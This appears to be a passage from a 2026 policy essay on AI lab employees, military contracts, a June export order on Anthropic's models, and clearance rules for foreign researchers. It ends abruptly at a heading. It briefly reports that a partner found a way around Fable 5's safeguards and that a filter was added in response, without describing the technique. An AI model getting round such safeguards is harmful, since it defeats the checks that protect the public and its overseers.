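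Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, almost 2,000 times the contract's maximum value. If signing had caused departures that reduced that valuation by 1%, shareholders would have lost $3.8 billion, more than the $2.2 billion in the last row. But the designation could also have reduced the valuation by 1% or more. Because both effects were so uncertain, managers could have used the numbers to justify either decision.

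On March 4, Anthropic was still trying to sign with limits, which was the best option in the earlier example. The Pentagon would not accept the limits Anthropic wanted.

Low staff turnover would not show that employees forced the refusal. They may stay at Anthropic because they trust it to keep its promises, or because they are waiting to sell their shares when it goes public.

### Leaders' convictions and the benefits of refusing

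The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders believed what they said. The red lines were in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start. Amodei defended them privately in December and January, before the dispute became a public test of the company's character. He also wrote an essay in January calling for limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In court, Anthropic argued that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company would say that in a lawsuit whatever its real reasons were, so the private emails are better evidence.

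Staff may still have had some influence earlier. Employees were asking about lethal operations in 2024, around the time Anthropic began its classified work, and the limits may have helped leaders reassure them. By 2026 employees also had money at stake, since the designation threatened the value of their shares shortly before a public offering. The *Post* reported that they supported Amodei anyway. If so, they behaved quite differently from what OpenAI's 2023 crisis might suggest about staff waiting to sell stock.

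A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic refused because it would look good. Michael wrote in his memo that the company had been using the negotiations for its "own public relations". The *Post* suggested that the stance could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers.

Anthropic did benefit from the publicity. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's app stores, and the company reported record sign-ups the following Monday, according to Fortune (2026). But the surge was in customers, not job applicants. It also came after the refusal, so managers could hardly have counted on it to make up for billions of dollars in lost revenue. If Anthropic had mainly wanted a public fight, it would also have had little reason to keep exchanging drafts with Michael after the designation had made it famous.

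Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested that Anthropic might also worry about setting a bad example for future versions of Claude, which will learn from news stories about the company, if it gave in. This is an outsider's guess, but Kahn reported that Anthropic's researchers had increasingly raised concerns about what Claude learns about its own character from such coverage.

### The weakened safety promise

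In the same month, Anthropic's leaders gave up a different promise, made in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety controls. Kahn reported that the new version commits Anthropic only to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic will also delay a model it thinks poses a significant risk of catastrophe, but only if it believes it has a clear lead over them. Jared Kaplan, the executive responsible for the policy, told *Time* that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

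The old promise was closer to Anthropic's founding purpose than any clause in a defense contract. If employees who joined for the mission could veto whatever conflicted with it, one might have expected them to block this change. Kahn, writing the same week, described no staff protest, though it was too soon to know whether anyone would resign. Some employees may have agreed with Kaplan that a lab that stopped while others continued would lose its influence without making anyone safer.

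Both decisions followed the leaders' own judgment, which makes it less likely that fear of resignations decided the Pentagon dispute. But the comparison is imperfect because the two promises affected employees differently. The red lines limited what a customer could do with Claude, so engineers could support them without giving up any of their own projects, while the old scaling policy could have forced them to stop training new models. It was also easier to rally behind the refusal, when the defense secretary had set a public deadline, than to organize against a revision of the company's own policy.

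## OpenAI and Google sign classified contracts over staff objections, 2026

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI and Google had both agreed to supply models to the Pentagon's classified networks for all lawful purposes. Employees at both companies had started objecting before either signed. OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within three days of its deal, but Google is not known to have changed its contract.

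### A letter across two companies

By February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers believed the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

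Their reasoning holds if each lab would rather refuse as long as the other does too. In the invented example from the start, signing as offered cost a lab $50 million after staff losses, and refusing cost it $500 million in penalties. Suppose the Pentagon would punish a lab that refused alone, but could not do without both labs and so would not punish them if both refused. Refusing would then cost a lab nothing if the other also refused, and $500 million if the other signed. A lab should refuse only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will, so good information about the other lab's plans could change its decision.

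The reasoning fails if a lab can profit from its rival's refusal. If being the only signer brought in an extra $200 million of business that the rival had given up, the lab would gain $150 million by signing, even if it were certain that the rival would refuse. OpenAI already knew that Anthropic had refused when it signed hours later. Executives could also learn from the letter only what the other company's employees wanted, not what its executives would do.

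The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that every signer was a current employee and let signers keep their names off the public list. About half of the signers had withheld their names when the total passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anonymity makes signing safer, but managers cannot tell whether anonymous signers would be hard to replace.

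By February 28, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed the joint letter, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The total later reached nearly 900 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*) and then nearly 1,000 (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). Neither report breaks down the total by company. The table uses the February 28 count and includes a separate letter that Google employees wrote in April. Its workforce figures for Google cover all of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

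| Protest | Signers | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven petition, 2018 | nearly 4,000 | about 85,000 | 5% |
| OpenAI, letter to the board, 2023 | 747 | 770 | 97% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google | 573 | about 200,000 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI | 93 | about 4,500 | 2% |
| Google, letter against classified work, 2026 | about 1,000 | about 200,000 | 0.5% |

If the later signers were split between the companies in the same proportion as the earlier ones, about 0.4% of Google's employees and 3% of OpenAI's eventually signed. Most Google employees don't work on building AI models, so the share among those who do was higher. Still, to match the Maven petition as a share of the workforce, the protest would have needed about 9,000 signatures at Google.

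More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking the company to apply Anthropic's red lines to its Gemini models, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Decoder. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

### The court brief

On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued the government, Dean and more than 30 other employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their views on a case. Protect Democracy's AI for Democracy Action Lab filed it on their behalf, according to the group's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026).

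The employees argued that the designation would harm public debate about AI and weaken the American industry. They also gave the court their technical opinion that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They thought someone had to set limits but did not insist that a company's contracts do it, writing that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails".

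The brief supported Anthropic but put little pressure on the signers' own employers. The signers asked a judge to act and did not threaten to stop working on anything. Even so, Dean's signature is striking because few people at Google would be harder to replace. Google still signed with the Pentagon seven weeks later.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines. The first two, bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, were close to Anthropic's. The third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

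The contract was weaker than this list suggests. It let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and its exceptions mostly restated legal limits that already applied. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. But the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and a model could combine that data into a detailed picture of someone's life. An official could argue that this was legal and not "unconstrained".

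The critics included OpenAI's own researchers Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin, who objected publicly, according to WrittenlyHub. According to TechRadar, another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, wrote that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

On March 2, Altman told staff in a memo that the contract would change, then published the memo on X, Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported. He had approached Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The two sides had agreed on new language but not yet formally signed it, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman later apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, Nolan reported.

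| Subject | Wording of February 27 | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "all lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" data prohibited |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | Excluded unless they make a new agreement |
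| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The new surveillance clause is an improvement because it covers purchased data, but it still has gaps. It prohibits only intentional surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that a model searching a large database for foreigners had picked up Americans by accident. It also begins with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might read as permitting any lawful surveillance. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the exclusion of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, but the exclusion does not appear in the new language that OpenAI quoted.

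The weapons clause depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can revise. OpenAI said later changes would not loosen the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they existed at the time. The only policy that the published text cites by date is a 2023 directive that regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and the rest could strengthen or weaken these terms.

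Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal, Nolan reported. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorization, which she called "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". The amendment dealt only with surveillance.

### Employees with clearances as a safeguard

OpenAI gives some employees a formal role in keeping the military within the company's red lines. It says engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It also says it can check for violations itself by running and updating classifiers, programs that detect prohibited requests. Anthropic had no comparable way to see what the military asked Claude to do.

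However, the published contract language doesn't mention these employees. "In the loop" could mean that they read individual requests, see occasional summaries or only help to improve the software. OpenAI doesn't say that they could stop an operation. It says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but executives would make that decision.

Cleared researchers could still have more leverage than most of their colleagues. If the contract depends on a small group that takes months to replace, a few refusals could disrupt it. But a researcher who resigned over a classified operation could not lawfully describe it to a newspaper or to colleagues without clearances. Outsiders might therefore learn little more than they did from employees who left OpenAI under its old exit agreements.

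### Staff pressure or the customer boycott

OpenAI's managers faced angry customers as well as angry employees. Some users boycotted ChatGPT, while Claude rose to the top of the app stores. Both kinds of pressure came over the same three days, so we can't tell from the timing which one swayed Altman.

Staff probably influenced the wording. Brown had complained about legal surveillance, and he said the updated language addressed his complaint. Altman also told employees about the change before he told the public. But outside critics had noticed the same gap, and a chief executive would normally tell staff about such a change whatever its cause.

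Customer pressure explains the amendment's contents slightly better than employee pressure does. Employees had objected to the terms on both surveillance and weapons, but the amendment reassured Americans that the military would not use OpenAI to spy on them and left the weapons clause unchanged. But a change to the weapons clause would also have been harder to get, since the Pentagon had just blacklisted a company for insisting on one.

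The Pentagon had its own reasons to accept the new surveillance language. It had always denied wanting to conduct mass domestic surveillance, and it needed to replace Claude quickly. Anthropic's final talks had failed partly over the analysis of bulk data about US residents, yet the Pentagon agreed to wording on that subject with OpenAI three days later. OpenAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" in the contract, and that concession may have mattered more to officials than the surveillance clause.

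### OpenAI's case for signing

OpenAI argued that the US military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own forces. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain risk designation. If other labs had received the same protections, signing might have protected the red lines better than another refusal would have.

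The company also claimed that its technical controls were better than a usage policy that nobody could check. It kept full discretion over its safety systems and would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. It argued that the cloud restriction made fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on board. This is a good argument about a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing about choosing targets, which a model can do from a data center before any weapon is launched.

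The technical controls address one of the staff's concerns, that a written promise would be worthless in a classified system. But they leave open what OpenAI's employees should do if the government insists a use is lawful and the company's researchers think it crosses a red line.

### Google's contract

By the morning of April 27, Washington time, hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their demand went well beyond Anthropic's red lines, since Anthropic had been willing to do classified work. Google signed its agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

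The letter had more than 560 signatures when news of the deal came out, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan estimated that it had about 1,000 a week later. The researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the contract or the letter because Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating.

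Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to provide access to its models through an API, which lets other software use them. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Jerusalem Post. In contract language quoted by PYMNTS, both parties agree that the military "should not" use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google also agreed that it cannot veto lawful government decisions and must adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

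These terms are weaker than OpenAI's. "Should not" expresses a wish, and the phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would permit mass surveillance under human supervision. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of surveillance and that Google's did not. He also read Google's terms as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that block lawful actions the government wants to take. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety systems.

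Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner raised the deal with Dean over lunch, proposed a framework that nobody evaluated and finally sent the chief executive a direct message. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Turner had unusual access for an employee and tried to create what the essay calls "internal cost for Google", but the company signed without adopting the framework.

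Managers defended the contract without discussing it in detail. Staff were told in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so, Nolan reported. The anonymous researcher complained that managers had not explicitly acknowledged the agreement to employees. According to Turner, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true only of the version Google adopted in February 2025, when it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

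Google's case for signing resembled OpenAI's. In an essay, Turner responds to the argument that Google should "work with Western democracies" and help them "beat China". Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so refusing would not have kept capable models away from the military. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Refusing might also have exposed Google to the penalties that Anthropic was fighting in court.

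The DeepMind researcher responded to the point about rivals by saying that today's models are too large and slow to run aboard a drone, but that contracts like this one set a precedent for more capable models. Once every supplier has accepted "any lawful purpose", a company that later wants stricter terms will find them much harder to get.

### Resignations and a union

Turner resigned in July (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori also quit and went public. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, attributed the resignation to current military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had recently left DeepMind or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

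Liguori had been working on AI to make Britain's electricity grid more efficient, and came to describe such work as "building the nice face of the devil". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) traces Liguori's activism to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud computing to Israel's government since 2021. The contract prevents the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

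Liguori's campaign won a concession from Google, but not on military work. DeepMind researchers' employment contracts barred them for life from criticizing the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that after Liguori made the clause public, Google began preparing to amend it, including for people who had already signed. OpenAI had given up its exit agreements under similar pressure in 2024. In both cases, the clause affected employees who had no interest in the original dispute, and the company had little to lose by changing it.

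Staff in London tried to gain more lasting influence by unionizing. In early May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and the union Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of DeepMind's UK employees. Computer Weekly reported that CWU members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favor of the request. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind had held no vote among its general employees, so the CWU result is weak evidence of opinion across the office.

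The unionizing employees wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. On May 20, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks went badly, and John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had handed the matter to human resources, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

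On November 12, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides such disputes, for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Ten days before the unions' request, Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices under a new law that gives unions access to workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

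By December 1, DeepMind's London staff expected to vote soon. Steinhorn said the union would represent 1,200 employees. Organizers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse projects they object to on ethical grounds, such as technology for automated killing. Managers reply that the law requires them to negotiate only over matters like pay, hours and holidays. They are probably right about the legal minimum, since UK law does not require an employer to bargain over its choice of customers. An individual's right to decline certain tasks is closer to an ordinary working condition, so the union is more likely to win that right than to get a contract canceled.

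Even that right could have a substantial effect if enough specialists used it, because managers would have to check whether particular engineers were willing to do the work before promising it to a customer. If only a few people used it, managers could assign the work to others.

### Why Google's staff won in 2018 and not in 2026

Google's employees had less success in 2026 than in 2018, although this time they were trying to stop a contract before the company signed it. Only some of the changes in between explain the result.

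Layoffs are one common explanation, and Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, adds that companies now believe AI may replace engineers. Both probably discouraged protest in Google's ordinary software teams. They explain less about DeepMind, which, according to Steinhorn, has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. Steinhorn's account relies heavily on union supporters, who have reason to emphasize their own leverage, but the high pay for AI researchers suggests that the researchers do have some leverage.

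Google had also closed many internal mailing lists after Maven, which fits the anonymous DeepMind researcher's report that colleagues had never heard of the letter. Employees still gathered hundreds of signatures for "We Will Not Be Divided" on an outside website within days, but closing the lists made it harder to reach people who weren't already following the issue. This helps explain why the 2026 protest was so small relative to the workforce, but not why managers ignored the AI researchers who did sign.

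In April 2024, Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus at its offices in New York and California, which made disruptive protest riskier. Employees who remember this may prefer letters to sit-ins, and may prefer to sign them anonymously. But Google fired people for disrupting its offices, not for signing a petition, and a researcher with offers from other labs has less to fear from dismissal than most people. Turner called the Pentagon deal "shameful" on X in April 2026 and remained at Google until July.

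After Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, protesters could no longer accuse it of breaking a promise that was still in force. The removal can't be the main reason they lost, because Google had made no such pledge when employees began protesting against Maven. It is better evidence of what Google's leaders wanted, since it cleared the way for military work a year before the Pentagon began punishing Anthropic.

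Rivals' contracts weakened Google employees' threat to leave. An employee who quit over Maven could find many technology companies with little military business. By May 2026, Nolan reported, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, which left Anthropic as the obvious choice for a researcher who wanted to keep building frontier models. Recruits had fewer alternatives too, so Google had less reason to fear losing them. The Pentagon had other possible suppliers in 2018 too, but by 2026 others had already signed, so Google could expect the whole industry to share the criticism.

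The treatment of Anthropic introduced a danger that did not exist in 2018. By late April, one court had suspended some of the government's penalties and another had left a designation in force, so Google could not assume that it would be safe to refuse. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Google was worth up to $200 million. Using the same rough figures as for Anthropic, with a cost of $4 million per departure and a possible penalty of $2 billion, Google's managers would have had to expect:

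- 50 departures to justify giving up the contract, or 9% of the roughly 560 people who had signed by then
- 100 departures if they saw a 10% chance of the penalty, or 18% of the signers
- 550 departures if they were certain of the penalty, or nearly all of the signers

These numbers may understate the danger to Google, which sells cloud computing to far more businesses than Anthropic does, including companies that work for the military. They are also based on the same cost for every departure, though losing a few leaders of the Gemini team would cost far more than $4 million each. Still, far fewer than 50 people are known to have resigned over the following months, so managers who bet that few signers would leave seem to have been right.

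It is hard to tell how much the threat mattered. Google's leaders might have signed without it, since they had already removed the weapons pledge and taken the 2025 agreement. But the threat and the rivals' contracts together explain more than anything that happened inside Google, because OpenAI also signed, without Google's history of closing Maven mailing lists and firing dozens of people over a sit-in.

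Public attention also helps explain why only OpenAI amended its contract. More people protested at Google than at OpenAI, though they made up a smaller share of the workforce, and Google's original terms were weaker. But Google largely escaped public attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's deal had not drawn the same public discussion and internal debate as OpenAI's. ChatGPT users could cancel a subscription in a minute, and many people knew of a reason to do so. The anonymous DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping people had moved on after all the anger at OpenAI.

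## Foreign nationals, security clearances and the June 2026 export order

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this included its own employees. The employees who protested at Google and OpenAI were deciding for themselves what work they would do, but here the government decided for part of Anthropic's staff. The order arose from a dispute about cybersecurity and lasted 18 days. It meant that a lab could lose the work of some of its researchers without any of them resigning.

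### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a license before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Executives had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*,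 citing *The New York Times*.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that selective compliance was impossible, because blocking users by location would not exclude a foreign-born engineer in the San Francisco office. That is true for customers, but Anthropic could have sorted its own staff by nationality within a few days, because US employers have to check each new hire's right to work.

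Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, but it didn't say what had prompted that fear, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Neither side accused an Anthropic employee of wrongdoing, and the foreign staff lost access because of what outsiders might do with the models.

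The explanations employees got from managers kept changing. NDTV reported that some workers first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Another asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" These messages are good evidence of confusion and alarm, but not of how many foreign employees thought about leaving.

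Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, speculated that safety-minded employees might welcome an order that slowed AI development, but he offered no evidence from inside Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A person can favor government power over dangerous models and still dislike this use of it, as Amodei did. He had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but with protections against arbitrary decisions.

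Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees, or to approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. On June 30, a further letter said a license was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

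Anthropic made concessions to end the shutdown. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. The shutdown had also cut off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Those commercial pressures would have pushed it to settle even if every employee had been a US citizen.

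### How export rules reach an employee

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology and source code as well as physical goods. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats the code as exported to France.

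Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which means someone who is not a US citizen, a green card holder or one of certain refugees and people with asylum. Anthropic's statement used the looser term "foreign national". The order therefore covered a British citizen on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card, and place of birth made no difference.

A deemed export needs a license only if the government controls that technology for the recipient's country. Companies normally check this on a published list, but in June 2026 no entry covered AI models. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have added model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, with which it notifies one company that it needs a license from that moment on. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau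 responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because a "release" has to reveal the technology itself. A person who types a question into Fable sees the answer, but never the weights or the source code. The government could respond that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations don't treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out its source code. A legal technology company made a similar argument in its June 23 lawsuit over the order.

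The objection is much weaker for employees who work directly with the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay sets them aside as a separate case, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. A court could therefore rule that Anthropic may serve foreign customers but still let the government keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model. Rozenshtein warned that this might lock out the people needed to fix the flaw that worried officials.

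### Licenses and technology control plans

An employer can apply for a license to let a foreign employee work with controlled technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials read for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employer has to keep the employee away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes skip the application under an exception, but Chinese citizens have no comparable one.

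Information about weapons can fall under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, which has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Under the ITAR, releasing information to a foreign national counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship. A release to a Canadian researcher who used to be a Chinese citizen is therefore an export to both Canada and China, while the EAR treats the researcher as Canadian.

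AI models make these rules harder to follow. An aerospace company knows which of its files contain controlled drawings and can restrict who opens them. But an unreleased model can answer an employee's question with controlled information that the employee didn't expect and that was never in any file. The lab may not know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR, the ITAR or neither.

Companies in other industries manage foreign employees' access with a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who may handle what. The Commerce Department looks for commitment from management, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that labs also log what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer, and vet employees according to the harm they could do:

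- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- Those who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would face questions about travel, contacts and financial ties abroad.
- The few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would go through something close to a government background investigation.

This is much better for a lab than a ban based on citizenship, because most foreign employees could keep doing most of their work. It would still change the experience of working there. An employee might hesitate to ask an internal model about surveillance law or autonomous weapons if a security team reads the logs, and a researcher with family in China would face more questions than one whose family is in the United States.

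California law complicates this kind of vetting. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone has to describe the inquiry to that person, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because investigators should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

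National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The help they may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting." Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send labs only a recommendation about each person's access. A lab could then keep foreign researchers it might otherwise have to exclude. But an employee could lose access without learning why, and the lab couldn't judge whether the recommendation was fair, which would be a serious problem for a company in a public fight with the administration.

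### Who can hold a security clearance

A security clearance is harder to get than permission under the export rules. Only US citizens are normally eligible, so a green card holder who can lawfully work with export-controlled technology still cannot join a classified project. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant, and a cleared person may see only the information their job requires.

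Investigators look into a candidate's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts. In recent years the process has often taken several months for access to secret information and about eight months for top secret. Some candidates get temporary access sooner. Close relatives abroad can lengthen the investigation, which matters at labs where many of the US citizens on staff are immigrants.

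The government occasionally grants a non-citizen a limited access authorization, but only when the person has rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. The authorization goes no higher than secret, excludes intelligence and nuclear weapons data, and covers only information that the United States would release to the person's own country. A British engineer might get one for a particular project, but a Chinese engineer almost certainly would not.

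### A mixed team and a classified evaluation

Suppose the government asks a lab to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers first build the testing software using harmless sample questions. Researchers then ask the model about weapons and read its answers, some of which may be export-controlled. Finally, someone compares the answers with a secret government document. The lab picks six employees for this work.

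| Employee | Build the software | Read the weapons answers | Read the secret document |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen with a secret clearance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen born in China, no clearance | Yes | Yes | After a clearance, probably months later |
| Indian citizen with a green card | Yes | Yes | No, except with a rare limited authorization |
| British citizen on a work visa | Yes | Possibly, with a license | No, except with a rare limited authorization |
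| Canadian citizen on a work visa, formerly a Chinese citizen | Yes | Depends on whether the EAR or the ITAR applies | Very unlikely |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | No, in practice | No |

All six can help with the software, three can clearly read the model's answers, and one can finish the job. If the government had also put the model under an order like the one in June, the last three could not have used it without a license.

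Like the cleared researchers at OpenAI, the single cleared employee could disrupt the project by refusing the work. The Chinese researcher may know the model better than anyone else on the team, but refusing would make no difference, because the law already bars the researcher from classified work. Clearance rules therefore give citizens more influence over classified contracts than equally talented foreign colleagues have.

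A lab can get around the shortage by letting the government do the classified work. Anthropic did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. The agency's experts tested Claude for nuclear risks and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its uncleared engineers could use to build a filter. But the lab's own researchers can't check the classified work.

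### How many researchers are foreign

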